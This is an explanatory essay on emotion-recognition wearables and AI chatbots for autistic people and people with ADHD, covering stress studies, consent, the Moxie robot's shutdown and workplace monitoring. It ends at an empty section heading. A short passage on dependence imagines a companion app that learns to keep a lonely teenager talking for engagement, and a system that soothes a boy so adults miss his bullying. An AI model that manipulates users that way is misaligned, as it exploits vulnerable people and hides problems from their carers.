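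A person may not want help even when a system reads their emotion correctly. *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) explored this with two of its own researchers, both PhD students who reported high stress. They wore smartwatches for 22 days. When the watch detected a bodily change that might mean stress, an app asked what was going on and whether it was positive, negative or neutral. If they wanted help, they could turn to a chatbot that each had customised.

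Participants logged 98 events and wanted help with only 22 of them. Twenty-five of the events were positive, such as celebrating an achievement. Of the 43 negative ones, they wanted help with 20, so even a watch that detected only negative events would have offered unwanted help more than half the time. For example, they could handle the stress of rushing for a flight without a chatbot, and when they were hungry, they needed food.

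The study involved two people who had designed their own chatbots, and it was not about autism or ADHD, so the figure of 22 in 98 could be very different for other users. But the reasons for that figure seem likely to apply more widely. A sensor may detect that someone is tense, but not whether the cause is trivial, welcome or already under control.

The advice also had to fit the problem. A step-by-step plan for fixing faulty code helped one researcher more than muscle relaxation did, and repeated suggestions to take a deep breath were frustrating. Prompts like these could set off the girl's cycle of buzzing.

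Many of the same researchers then built EmBot, an app that starts a conversation when stress is detected. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (Dongre, Neupane and colleagues, 2026), 15 mental health clinicians and researchers tried the app or a mock-up of it. They liked the idea of a chatbot that starts the conversation, but worried about false detections and about users ignoring notifications after getting too many. They suggested capping the number of alerts and explaining each one, for example by mentioning a raised heart rate. EmBot lets the user confirm or reject a detection before the conversation continues.

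The experts also worried that people may give a chatbot more authority when it seems to have evidence from their own body, and treat its guesses as clinical advice. A user with alexithymia could find it especially hard to disagree. These are informed opinions rather than results, because the researchers simulated every detection and no one used the app in daily life.

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 60 adults over four weeks. Half used a chatbot that could draw on data from a smart ring, including sleep, activity and heart rate, and half used one that could draw only on past conversations. Both groups chatted every other day, so the study tested whether body data improve a scheduled conversation, not whether a chatbot should interrupt someone at a stressful moment.

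On a stress scale from 0 to 40, the average fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The difference between the groups was not significant. The researchers did not assign people at random, and the ring group started with more stress, so its average had further to fall towards a typical score. More of the ring group praised the chatbot for tailoring its replies (44.4% against 14.3%), but they didn't rate its recommendations as better.

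In the ring group, 48.1% of people reported problems with the sensor or tracking. The ring recorded some runs as swimming, and the chatbot told one person who had slept well that they had slept badly. Shimgekar and colleagues recommend presenting body data as "a question, not a verdict", and letting the person's own account override it. Their study excluded anyone with a clinical mental health diagnosis, so it provides little evidence of how autistic people or people with ADHD would get on with such a chatbot.

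### Tools for autistic teenagers and for ADHD

*Emotionally Adaptive AI Companions for Supporting Routine Management in Autistic Adolescents* (Iwendi, Uwah and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype companion for autistic teenagers who find changes of routine stressful. The companion estimates a user's emotion from their face and tone of voice, then picks a response such as reassurance. Caregivers' records are meant to improve its choices over time.

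The test was very weak, and its results don't support Iwendi and colleagues' description of the system as robust. The most accurate of three neural networks was right 48% of the time, so a companion that relied on it would respond to the wrong emotion about half the time. The best F1 score was 0.31 out of 1. The tone of voice and the user feedback were simulated, so the reported 87.5% acceptability of reassurance doesn't show that any autistic teenager liked it. Torrado and colleagues did try a smartwatch with real users, but two autistic people are far too few to show that it works.

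For ADHD, the best evidence is still Romanowicz and colleagues' trial, in which about half of the children had the condition. The system alerted a parent, who decided what to do. This has a clear advantage over a buzz on the child's wrist, because a parent who sees the child playing happily on a trampoline can ignore the alert. The alerts also reminded parents to stay calm because, according to Romanowicz in the Miami Herald, an agitated parent can't soothe a child.

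The children wore their watches more than 75% of the time, which was the trial's main measure of success. The trial went well as a test of whether families would use the system.

The origin of the heart-rate trigger is a reason for caution. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care* describes the earlier pilot with ten children in hospital, in which software distinguished calm periods, playful periods and periods leading up to disruptive behaviour with 80.9% accuracy. A heart rate above 129 beats per minute suggested play, which probably explains why the alerts in the later trial had an upper limit of 129. That limit would prevent many false alarms during games, but it could also block alerts for a child whose distress raises their heart rate to 135.

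The team is recruiting for a second trial. According to Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of PISTACHIO 2.0*, children aged 3 to 7 must give age-appropriate assent and be willing to wear the watch, and they may keep taking stimulants. No published trial seems to have tested a chatbot or companion that responds automatically to the emotions of teenagers or adults with ADHD. Unwanted prompts might be especially disruptive for them, because someone who struggles to concentrate may not get back to work after an interruption.

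### Typical answers and atypical users

Even when a system identifies an emotion correctly, a response written by a language model may not suit the person. The model predicts which words are likely to come next, based on a very large amount of human writing, so its answer to "I'm stressed" will tend to be one that suits most people who say so.

*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) argues that this can be dangerous for psychiatric patients. If someone writes that a drug cartel is after them and asks what to do, advice to call the police or hide would be sensible for most people, but it could strengthen the delusion of someone with paranoid delusions. Patients may also read harmless replies in unusual ways. Some could take "Do everyone a favour, please", normally a polite request, as an instruction to kill themselves.

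The argument is about psychiatric patients, and autism and ADHD don't cause delusions. But a milder version plausibly applies to autistic people and people with ADHD. A chatbot might advise a stressed autistic woman to call a friend when she is exhausted from a day of talking to people. It might tell a man with ADHD to sit still and focus on his breathing when pacing is what calms him. Both suggestions are good advice for many people, and neither is obviously wrong from the text alone.

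Users can tell the chatbot what suits them, and current models can remember that someone hates breathing exercises. A human helper who doesn't know the person may give the same stock advice. Garcia and colleagues accept that better instructions and further training can reduce the problem, but argue that neither can remove it. They propose introducing such systems in stages, with the option of withdrawing them if they don't suit their users.

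Automatic triggering makes it harder for a chatbot to work out what's wrong. Someone who opens a chatbot usually starts by explaining the problem. If a watch starts the conversation, the model may have only a heart rate and the words "distress likely", so it has to base the rest on what would be true of most people. Someone who loses speech when distressed may be unable to correct its mistakes.

### Dependence and manipulation

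If a watch always starts the breathing exercise, the girl may never learn to notice her own rising tension. She may equally learn from the watch what tension feels like and stop needing it. Researchers could find out by taking the watch away for a month and seeing how she copes, but Shimgekar and colleagues, for example, did not follow their participants after the study ended.

People can also depend emotionally on an AI companion. Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* describes Elías López, a 34-year-old autistic man who practises conversation with AI characters in an app called Paradot. He says this has given him more confidence with colleagues and helped him tell people that he is autistic, but he complains that the characters "say 'yes' to everything". Catherine Lord, a psychologist who specialises in autism, worries that using such apps without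 a therapist's guidance could deepen a person's isolation, and says there is a lack of data showing that they help.

Data on what happens when children form relationships with AI are also scarce, according to Shah and Murphy-Reuter's *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* (August 2026). Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. A child who talks to a robot after school may be practising for friendships, avoiding them, or just enjoying the robot.

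Manipulation is easier to predict than to document. Suppose a companion app detects sadness in a teenager's voice late at night. One evening it suggests going to sleep, and another evening it asks him to stay and talk. If the company measures success by time spent in the app, the software will learn to ask him to stay, even if nobody at the company intends any harm.

A system that responds automatically to emotion can also mislead people when its only goal is to calm the user. Suppose a boy is upset because classmates tease him, and a robot starts his favourite game whenever he looks frustrated. The game calms him and his heart rate drops, so the adults have less reason to ask what was wrong. A developer who wants to help the boy would need to measure more than how quickly he calms down.

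### When the company closes

Moxie was a small robot that the company Embodied designed to teach social skills to autistic children. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, told Scientific American that Moxie's ability to understand children's emotions was becoming "unreal", and that children could easily think of the robot as a real being. In late 2024, about four years after Moxie's launch, Embodied announced that it was shutting down.

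Embodied's *Closing FAQs* said that an investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so it would stop working altogether, probably within days. The company would not give refunds, but said it would try to prioritise purchases from the previous 30 days if it found a buyer. Its terms of service had allowed it to end the service at any time without notice. The company promised to delete children's data when it dissolved, but said any buyer would receive the data instead.

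Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes a video in which Moxie asks a user to share a favourite memory before they say goodbye. Longreads (2026), summarising Sara Harrison's report in MIT Technology Review, quotes a parent who wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed."

Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* later let families run the robot from their own computer, provided they installed an update before the servers closed at the end of January. The release came with no technical support and no guarantee that it would work or be secure. Children whose parents were not comfortable setting up a server still lost Moxie.

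*Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) analysed Embodied's messages and users' online reactions. It found that parents had to handle the technical work, the explanations and their children's feelings, because the company had no proper plan for ending the relationship. People who post online about a closure are probably more upset than those who don't, so the study can't show how many children suffered or for how long. *I Don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 72 people in the United States, who spread the responsibility among the company, the developers, parents and the government.

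Closures can hurt adults too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied online communities of people who use AI companions and found that some users reported grief comparable to losing a person. An update that changes a companion's character can have the same effect as a shutdown. According to the paper, no platform has deliberately designed an ending for these relationships.

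If a company stops supporting a tool, the loss may be particularly hard for an autistic child who relies on routine, or for someone who depends on that one device to calm down. Before buying, a family or school should find out whether the tool works without the company's servers and how much notice the company must give before ending support. Keeping a copy of the calming strategies elsewhere, such as on paper, also helps.

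### Help that the user can start and stop

None of these problems is a reason to deny people quick, private help. A teenager who is panicking at two in the morning can't usually reach a therapist and may not want to wake a parent. He can use a chatbot or a familiar calming routine at once, without tiring anyone or having to explain himself to someone who might judge him. A person who can't speak when distressed may find pressing one button much easier than asking for help.

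How quickly a system responds may matter a great deal. In Neupane and colleagues' study, a researcher who used a chatbot straight after each event wanted help with 16 of 48 events, while one who waited until the evening wanted help with 6 of 50. Timing may not fully explain the difference, since they were different people using different chatbots, but many small stresses would have passed by the evening.

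If the user starts the warm earpiece, the music or the conversation, there are no false alarms, because the software doesn't have to recognise any emotion. The earpiece that Zitz and colleagues built already works this way in its manual mode. A tool like this also needs to store and share much less data about the person.

The main argument for automatic detection is that some people don't notice their distress until it is too late to press a button for help. This is a serious argument, especially for people with alexithymia and young children. But there is little evidence that using sensors to trigger support improves outcomes. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study in which people completed more stress exercises when a sensor prompted them than when prompts followed a schedule, but their stress did not fall significantly more.

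A reasonable compromise is for the sensor to trigger an offer of a break and for the person to decide whether to take it. The watch could give one gentle pulse that means "do you want a break?", then do nothing unless the wearer taps it. Wearers could choose the options in advance, while calm, and turn the system off without giving a reason. Researchers could test this by giving the same people a button in some weeks, sensor-triggered offers in others and randomly timed offers in the rest, then asking them which weeks were better.

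## Who consents, and who decides what a person feels

A parent or carer often decides whether someone wears an emotion-recognition watch, so the wearer may have had no say, even if they are free to ignore its prompts to take a break. The watch may also record other people without anyone asking them. If its reading contradicts what the wearer says they feel, someone has to decide which to believe.

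### The people affected

If a nine-year-old autistic girl wears a wristband with a microphone at home and at her after-school club, she supplies most of the data and suffers most from a wrong reading. Her parents give legal permission, but they also want warnings and reassurance from the band, so their interests aren't identical to hers.

The club leader who receives the alerts should have a say as well. If most alerts are false, it may be reasonable to ignore some of them, but the leader could still get the blame if the girl then hurts herself. The microphone also picks up the leader's voice all afternoon.

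The other children at the club and the grandmother who visits on Sundays get nothing from the band and may not know that it records sound. It could also register another child's crying as the girl's. There seem to be no published studies of what bystanders think of emotion-recognition tools.

Getting permission from everyone in a playground is impractical, so the best protection is to collect less. The band could measure loudness and pitch, then discard the sound before anyone can listen to it. Teeters's chest camera avoided much of the problem by pointing at its wearer. People nearby should also be able to see when a device is recording and ask the wearer to pause it.

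### What valid consent requires

People can give valid consent only if they have the relevant information, understand it, are free to refuse and can change their minds later. For an emotion-recognition band, the information includes what it measures, who sees the readings, how long the company keeps them and how often they are wrong. If the company has never tested the band on people with ADHD, it should tell customers who have ADHD.

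A consent form may not be enough for a person to understand what they are agreeing to. The Transmitter's *Decisional capacity and informed consent, explained* points out that some autistic people need someone to explain a study's risks and benefits in a way they can follow. For a wristband, that could mean letting the person wear it for an afternoon and see on a phone exactly what a parent would see.

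Consent is free if refusing has no bad consequences, which is hard to guarantee when a school or an employer is asking. Withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it, and the person should be able to have earlier recordings deleted.

Asking for consent once works better for surgery than for a sensor that records for months. A teenager who agrees in September can't know that the sensor will be recording during a painful argument in November. By then, an update may have added new emotion labels, or a parent may have shared the readings with a teacher.

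*Beyond yes or no* (Mills, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, used in a project in which over 600 children helped to design games about the law. Some had special educational needs, but the project was not specifically about autism or ADHD. The researchers gave the children an illustrated "assent mat", which explained their rights and let them choose how far to take part in each session. Three schools included every child unless a parent or child objected. No parent withdrew a child, perhaps because the schools strongly supported the project. Some children still used the mat to limit what they did, so their parents' agreement was a poor guide to what they wanted on a particular day.

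Asking people to renew their consent may be especially useful for those with ADHD, although no published study seems to have tested this. Adults with ADHD can make their own decisions, but someone who struggles with long forms may skim the consent form, and anyone can forget that a band they have worn for weeks is still recording. If an app asked for permission constantly, people would soon dismiss the requests without reading them. It could instead send a short weekly summary of what it recorded and who looked at it, with a button to stop. It could also stop recording after three months unless the wearer renews consent, so that monitoring doesn't continue just because they forgot about it.

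### Assent and refusal without words

Children can generally give only assent, which *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* defines as an "uncoerced indication of willingness" to take part. Refusing is called dissent, and someone who has assented can later withdraw it. *Assent as a Human Right* (Syed, 2026), a training course for the Organization for Autism Research, also distinguishes assent from compliance. A boy who holds out his wrist for the band every morning because adults expect it is complying, and he may hate wearing it.

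Researchers often give few details of how they checked for assent. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* cites a review of 187 behavioural studies with assent procedures, only 28 of which described them in detail.

Some adults also need help making decisions. According to *A Tale of Two Capacities*, the guidelines for research with these adults are much like those for research with children. Even if a legal representative has consented, researchers should find out whether the person wants to take part and respect any dissent, including dissent shown through physical signs of distress. The adult also has a right to support in making the decision. If a man with limited speech can show his decision by choosing between two pictures after wearing a band for ten minutes, his sister shouldn't decide for him.

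People who speak little can refuse in many ways. Mills and colleagues cite a review that found children as young as two can express preferences without words, and they list silence, hesitation and nonsensical answers among the signs of dissent in older children. A person with a sensor might pull it off, hide it under a cushion or stiffen when someone reaches for their wrist. Syed's course teaches practitioners to write a separate assent and dissent protocol for each learner, which makes sense because one child's refusal may look like another's ordinary fidgeting.

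*Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* reports that most of the young people in one study tolerated a sensor with some support. Most chose to cover it with a sweatband, and some earned rewards such as time on an iPad. Those who did not tolerate it were more likely to speak very little. A reward may help a child get used to something unfamiliar, but it can also get a child to comply with something they don't want. One way to tell the difference is to stop the reward and see whether the child still keeps the sensor on.

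If someone takes off a sensor band, the system should stop collecting data and record "not worn", without guessing their emotion. The band may have slipped off, so a carer can offer it again later, but nobody should force it back on or turn on a camera to fill the gap. Alerting a parent instantly would usually be a mistake too, because a child who gets a lecture every time the band comes off can't really refuse to wear it.

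If people who speak little refuse more often, respecting their refusals will leave researchers with less data about them, so the software may work worse for them. The solution is to make sensors that they don't mind wearing.

### A 12-year-old who refuses the band

Leo is an imaginary 12-year-old autistic boy who bites his arm when he gets very upset, about twice a month. His mother wants him to wear a band that would alert her when he is becoming agitated. Leo says that the band itches and that his feelings are none of her business.

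His mother has a serious argument. The bites sometimes break the skin, and she can't always tell when one is coming. In *Challenging Behaviors in Children with Nonverbal Autism*, 55% of 40 parents and professionals said they couldn't consistently anticipate such behaviour, and 67.5% thought a wearable would be useful for preventing crises. A mother can step in early without trying to control her son. Carers quoted in *Emotion Regulation in Autism* wanted to do so to offer reassurance, a distraction or some space.

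The strength of this argument depends on how well the band works. If it misses 45% of episodes, the same share of moments that the New York classroom model missed, it would warn her before an average of 1.1 of Leo's two monthly episodes. If she could prevent half of those, the band would prevent roughly one episode every two months. Leo would have to wear it for about 360 hours a month, at 12 hours a day. Even this estimate is generous, because the classroom model was very poor at identifying self-injury.

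Forcing Leo to wear the band could also cause episodes. Over a quarter of the people surveyed in *Challenging Behaviors in Children with Nonverbal Autism* thought a device's wires might provoke problem behaviour. Leo's band has no wires, but he has already said it itches.

The second argument concerns what Leo learns from being overruled. According to *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis*, adults who persist until an autistic child gives in may teach rigid compliance, which few parents want in their other children. Leo will soon be a teenager and will have to tell doctors, friends and partners what he doesn't want done to his body. He has just objected clearly in words, and if that fails, he may conclude that only throwing the band at the wall will work.

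Parents overrule 12-year-olds about seat belts and medicine, and *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* allows exceptions to the right to withdraw assent when there is an "overwhelmingly compelling reason". Seat belts reliably prevent serious injuries, but nobody has shown that agitation alerts prevent any injuries, and the alerts also report a boy's feelings to his mother.

Leo and his mother could also try less intrusive options. They could spend a month writing down what happened before each bite. If most bites follow noisy meals, he could eat somewhere quieter. He could carry a card that means "leave me alone for ten minutes", or try a softer band that alerts only him. He might agree to share its alerts on car journeys but not in his bedroom.

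His mother should not make him wear the band. That could change if he were seriously injuring himself, the other options had failed, and a trial he had agreed to had shown that the band gave useful warnings. Even then, she should set a date for him to stop wearing it and let him choose who sees the readings.

### What people say they would accept

Leo's wish to control who sees his feelings is common. For *A Study on the Perceptions of Autistic Adolescents towards Mainstream Emotion Recognition* (2018), Oude Nijeweme-d'Hollosy, Notenboom and Banos interviewed ten autistic people aged 10 to 18 about devices that could help others understand their emotions. They also surveyed 18 parents of autistic children and 54 autistic adults, who answered about their own adolescence.

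The interviewees generally liked the idea. Nine of the ten would let their parents see their emotions, while the tenth wanted nobody but himself to see them. Eight wanted to decide when others could look, depending on the time and place. They asked for a clear on/off button, which all of them thought should be red, and one suggested a button to pause the measurements for half an hour.

Seven preferred a smartwatch, three preferred a patch on the skin and nobody preferred an infrared camera. Eight felt the camera was staring at them before anyone had turned it on. They suggested unplugging it or moving out of its view to stop it, but found neither convenient. In the survey, 49 of the 72 respondents said that being filmed bothered the adolescent in question.

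The interviewees' social worries also varied with the device. They rated the patch 6.84 out of 10 for use at home but 4.65 for school, partly because they worried about what their peers would say. The smartwatch scored slightly higher for school than for home.

These results probably make such devices look more acceptable than they are. The researchers interviewed only adolescents who could communicate well and wanted to take part. A trusted adult, such as a parent or teacher, sat in the room, which may have made it awkward to say "I don't want my parents to see this". The interviewees had handled the devices for only a few minutes and had never lived with one that misread them.

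Autistic people in the focus groups described in *You Feel Like You Kind of Walk Between the Two Worlds* warned that some people may not want others to detect their internal state. They also thought the technology might be more useful for people with more complex needs than for themselves. This is a reasonable guess, but people with more complex needs are the least able to confirm it.

No published study seems to have asked people with ADHD what they would accept from software that infers their emotions. In the closest study, *Adaptive Captioning with Emotional Cues* (Ubur, Rho and Gracanin, 2025), 24 people, seven of them with ADHD, tried captions that showed a lecturer's emphasis and mood. A version with highlighted keywords required the least mental effort, while one that added emojis and icons caused the most frustration. Each version came with a different lecture, so the topic may explain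 part of the difference. The researchers recommend letting users turn each feature on or off, which would also be sensible for an emotion-sensing wristband. But people who accept captions about a lecturer's mood may still object to a sensor that reports their own.

### Who is believed when a reading contradicts the person

A girl says she is fine, but an app that tracks her pulse displays "distress likely". Her pulse is the same whatever she says, but it can't establish what she feels. This becomes a problem when a parent or teacher treats "distress likely" as a measurement and her answer as denial.

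Autistic people have particular reason to worry about who decides what they feel. In *Automating autism* (2020), Keyes, who is autistic, examined 82 papers on using AI to diagnose autism, as well as publicity about Daivergent, a company that hires autistic people to label data for AI. Both portrayed autistic people as poor at communicating and as unreliable sources on themselves. In one diagnostic study, for example, the researchers called the parents the "participants", although the data covered autistic people up to age 17.

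Keyes traces this attitude partly to Baron-Cohen's theory that autistic people have trouble understanding other minds. Some philosophers think that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place. If so, a person who doesn't understand others may seem not to understand themselves either. Keyes asks whose view would count if an autistic person disputed an algorithm's diagnosis. A company's promise to hear complaints achieves little if its staff assume that autistic customers don't know their own feelings.

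Keyes makes a good criticism of how people write about autism, but it is weaker evidence of what happens to users. Keyes did not study emotion recognition or follow anyone who had disputed a result. Some researchers may have relied on parents because the children were very young. Still, the pattern also appears outside diagnosis. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) found that most studies of robots and autism left autistic people out of the design stage, and nearly a fifth did not include their perspectives at any stage.

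### The argument for affective sovereignty

One response is to give people the final say over what their emotions mean, a principle known as affective sovereignty. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (Kim, 2026) traces the idea to a job candidate whom video interview software had scored as low in enthusiasm. She said she had been nervous and that restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to challenge the score.

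Kim proposes building the principle into the software, with one mathematical penalty when the system contradicts what a user reports and another when it manipulates them. The system asks the user when it is uncertain. In simulations, this cut the share of cases in which the system contradicted the user from 32.4% to 14.1%, but it left about 70% of decisions to the user. Kim sees that as respect, though a tired user might find so many questions a burden. A planned study with 48 people had not yet taken place when Kim reported these results.

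Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that better software could never take over the authority to decide what a person feels. The argument starts with the people who label recordings. Suppose half of all possible raters would call a clip "confused" and half "disappointed". Hiring more raters would measure that split more precisely but would not remove it. Inoshita calls the split irreducible, unlike the error that comes from asking too few people.

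One measure of the split is the chance that two randomly chosen raters would pick different labels:

D = 1 − (the sum of each label's squared share)

For an even split between two labels, D = 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. A developer who has only n raters will, on average, get too low a figure. If you pick a rater at random twice from a group of n, there is a 1 in n chance of picking the same person, who can't disagree with themselves. The average result is therefore:

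D × (1 − 1/n)

With five raters, this gives 0.4 instead of 0.5. With one rater, it is always 0, so even a clip people would disagree about looks clear. A program trained on such labels may then output "confused" with high confidence.

Inoshita adds that nobody should treat a system's output as the final word on a quantity the system can't recover. A kitchen scale marked in grams, for example, can't show which of two spoonfuls is half a gram heavier. Inoshita argues that the final say should go to the person having the emotion, who knows the most about its context and whose self-image may suffer from a wrong label. This authority rests on people's responsibility for making sense of their own lives, not on a claim that they are always right about their feelings.

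The mathematics gives little support to this attractive conclusion. A developer may be able to measure disagreement between raters even if it can't be removed. With two labels and several hundred raters, a developer could estimate it quite well. Inoshita's case is stronger with more than 20 emotions to choose from and only five raters.

A bigger problem is that the split describes what observers think, and observers can agree and be wrong. If every rater thinks an autistic woman in severe pain looks calm, D is zero. Inoshita accepts that a system may have limited authority when disagreement is low, but this is when the woman most needs people to believe her. The better reasons for letting her decide are that she knows things the raters don't and has to live with the consequences. Her mother may know many of those things too, and Inoshita leaves open how to assign authority when several people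 share the context.

### A second source for people with alexithymia

Giving people the final say over what they feel doesn't help much if they can't tell. Connor, an autistic participant in *You Feel Like You Kind of Walk Between the Two Worlds*, said that he often doesn't realise he is panicking until 30 minutes in. He thought heart-rate monitoring sounded really useful. If a band alerted him after five minutes, he would have another 25 to leave the room or call someone. A false alarm would take a moment's thought, provided that only he received it.

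Like him, many autistic people find their emotions confusing. In Oude Nijeweme-d'Hollosy and colleagues' survey, 44% of autistic adults said they were often or very often confused about what they felt, and 61% of parents said the same of their children. Telling such people to trust their feelings and ignore the data would deny them help many of them want.

A second source of information is useful even if it is less reliable than the person, as long as it makes different mistakes. Connor misses the early stages of panic, which a heart-rate sensor may catch. The sensor also registers climbing stairs as panic, but Connor knows when he has just climbed them. A camera that reads his face might add much less if his expression barely changes when he panics.

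The band should show him his pulse and let him name the emotion. A label such as "anxious" could make him doubt his own feelings, as the Microsoft mirror made some of its users doubt theirs.

Other people should generally act on the person's own account of how they feel. They can use a reading as a reason to ask, but if the person answers "I'm fine", that answer should replace the reading in any record. Emergencies are an exception, but there is usually other evidence in an emergency besides the app's reading. A carer who sees someone running towards a road should stop them, whatever the app shows and whatever the person says they feel.

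### Four approaches for robots that read faces

Developers can also avoid some of these conflicts by limiting what a system infers. Bryant and Howard, in *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions*, compare four approaches for robots and rate the risks of each:

| Approach | What the robot does | Invasion of privacy | Biased results | Misuse of data | Problems with consent |
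|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use | Does not analyse expressions | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Visible cues | Detects a smile or frown but infers no emotion | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Informed consent | Reads expressions only if the user has explicitly agreed | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Contextual appropriateness | Follows built-in rules about when reading expressions is acceptable, without asking each time | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

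Not using emotion recognition is the safest approach on every measure, but Bryant and Howard point out that it could make a robot seem socially inept and lose some of the technology's benefits. Under the visible-cues approach, a robot would detect a child's frown without concluding that she is angry. This suits autistic children better than guessing at emotions, although a therapist told that a child is frowning may still assume she is angry.

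The ratings are Bryant and Howard's judgements, not measurements, and some seem optimistic. They rate informed consent as low risk for consent problems, which is fair for an adult who understands the robot and can turn it off, but less convincing for a six-year-old whose parents signed a form, or for the brother who walks into the room. They rate contextual appropriateness as low risk for bias because developers could tailor its safeguards to particular groups, but they concede that this is difficult and that the approach is still mostly an aspiration.

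These approaches also work better together, because a therapy robot that has a child's consent could still make unreliable guesses about her emotions, and one that detects only visible movements could still film her without asking. The robot could instead ask her before each session, detect only visible movements and turn its camera off at all other times.

### What happens to the recordings later

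A family that agrees to one use of a recording may not expect later uses. Researchers have used videos from the charades game *Guess What?* both to test emotion-recognition services and to predict which children were autistic. The families may well have agreed to both uses, but a parent might be happy to help improve a game and still not want software to assess their child for autism.

Reusing recordings means fewer children have to sit through sessions. If each team has to collect its own data, some children may go through deliberately upsetting tasks for data that already exist. Sharing recordings also lets other researchers check whether a reported accuracy is real.

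Labelled recordings of a child can be kept and used for years. A company could store three years of a boy's "agitated" readings and later sell its data to an insurer, which wouldn't know that half the readings were taken while he was jumping on a trampoline. Embodied, for instance, would have passed children's data to any buyer. Deleting the original video wouldn't remove the readings, and deleting both wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from them.

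Companies and researchers should therefore ask for consent to each use separately. A parent could agree to alerts at home but refuse to let the company train new products on the recordings or share them with other researchers. If someone corrects a reading, the correction should go everywhere the reading was sent. When the boy turns 18, whoever still holds the recordings should ask him what to do with them, and delete them if he doesn't reply.

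## Monitoring by schools and employers, and what the law allows

A school or employer can reuse old readings for a new purpose without installing anything. For example, a call centre might give employees wristbands so that they know when to rest, then use the readings to decide whom to promote. The European Union bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions that cover some help for autistic people. The United States and the United Kingdom seem to have no equivalent national ban, so people there must rely mainly on disability and privacy law.

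### How support turns into monitoring

Suppose Daniel, an autistic man who works in a call centre, finds angry callers exhausting. His employer gives the team wristbands that buzz when the wearer's pulse and movements suggest stress, so the wearer can step outside for a few minutes. In January, only Daniel sees his readings. In March, the supplier starts storing them to produce a weekly summary, meant to help users find patterns. In June, his team leader gets access so she can schedule breaks. In November, a new manager preparing appraisals sees that Daniel was "stressed" in 31% of his readings, compared with a team average of 12%.

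Each change had a sensible reason, and Daniel may have welcomed the first two. But a false alarm that sent him on a short walk in April counts against him in November. He can't easily dispute it because he doesn't remember what he was doing at 3:15 on a Tuesday seven months earlier.

Collecting more readings won't necessarily make the comparison fairer. Suppose the software wrongly labels 10% of calm moments "stressed" for most employees but 25% for Daniel, because he rocks while he listens. Random errors tend to even out over a year, but this error always makes Daniel look worse, so a longer record would only make the manager more confident in a difference the software created.

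*Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023), a review of 43 articles, describes a similar change across the industry. Developers first built these tools mainly for health care, then increasingly for commercial customers, who face fewer restrictions on how they use the data. Readings collected over months might reveal depression that an employee had chosen not to mention. Katirai writes that the software may expose what people want to keep private if it works, and may give others false beliefs about them if it doesn't.

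*Don't go reading my emotions* points out that AI can help people interpret others' emotions and can also monitor how customer service workers perform. Inventors have applied for patents on workplace systems that they say can detect what employees feel, and many of these systems would prompt decisions that affect people's jobs. The applications show what inventors think employers might buy, but not whether anyone has built the systems.

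A pupil with ADHD could have an experience like Daniel's. An app that reminds him when his attention drifts might start sending his teacher a weekly score, which then affects his grade for effort. No published study seems to have followed a tool through these stages with autistic people or people with ADHD, so both stories are hypothetical warnings.

### What has happened in hiring, classrooms and exams

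Employers have used software that analyses candidates' faces and voices. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes how Airtame, a company with about 100 employees, hired the German firm Retorio to screen applicants. Candidates recorded 60-second answers to two or three questions. An algorithm analysed their expressions, voices and words, gave each person a personality profile, and ranked them for the recruiter. In South Korea, AI interviews became so common that job coaches had clients practise for them.

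An Airtame manager said the profiling worked, and had a chart in which the performance of several recent sales recruits tracked their personality scores. That is too small a sample to establish this. The company also couldn't know how well the people it rejected would have done, and they are the ones a bad test would harm.

Researchers have measured racial bias in emotion-recognition software, although not with autistic candidates. Lauren Rhue of the University of Maryland tested two services on photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ labelled Black players angry twice as often as white players. When expressions were ambiguous, Microsoft's service labelled Black players contemptuous three times as often as white players. The study didn't show that anyone lost a job because of this bias.

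Emotion-recognition software could plausibly put autistic job candidates at a disadvantage. Foster and colleagues found that commercial software labelled autistic adults' mild expressions neutral more often than other people's, so an employer who wants enthusiasm might score autistic candidates lower. Nobody seems to have measured how many autistic people or people with ADHD have missed out on jobs this way. Rejected candidates rarely learn how an employer scored them, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the harm is rare.

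A report by the campaign group ARTICLE 19 on emotion recognition in Chinese education, cited by Katirai, describes resistance from administrators, teachers and students. It shows that schools have used the technology and that people objected to it, but not that it damaged anyone's education. ARTICLE 19 also warns that such systems "impose norms about neurotypical behavior on people who do not display it".

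McStay, another researcher cited in Katirai's review, points to a lack of evidence that emotion recognition in schools won't cause harm. This argument is about who should bear the burden of proof. It is strong when pupils can't easily refuse, but it isn't evidence that harm has occurred.

Proctoring software, which monitors students through a webcam during online exams, might flag a student with ADHD for cheating because they often look away from the screen, or label an autistic student anxious because they rock. There seem to be no published figures on how often emotion-detecting software makes these mistakes.

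Katirai cites research that links biometric surveillance of employees with burnout, stress and weaker commitment to their employer. This is the closest evidence of measured harm from monitoring, though it doesn't concern autistic workers specifically. It suggests that a band meant to reduce Daniel's stress could add to it once his manager can see the readings.

### What the EU bans

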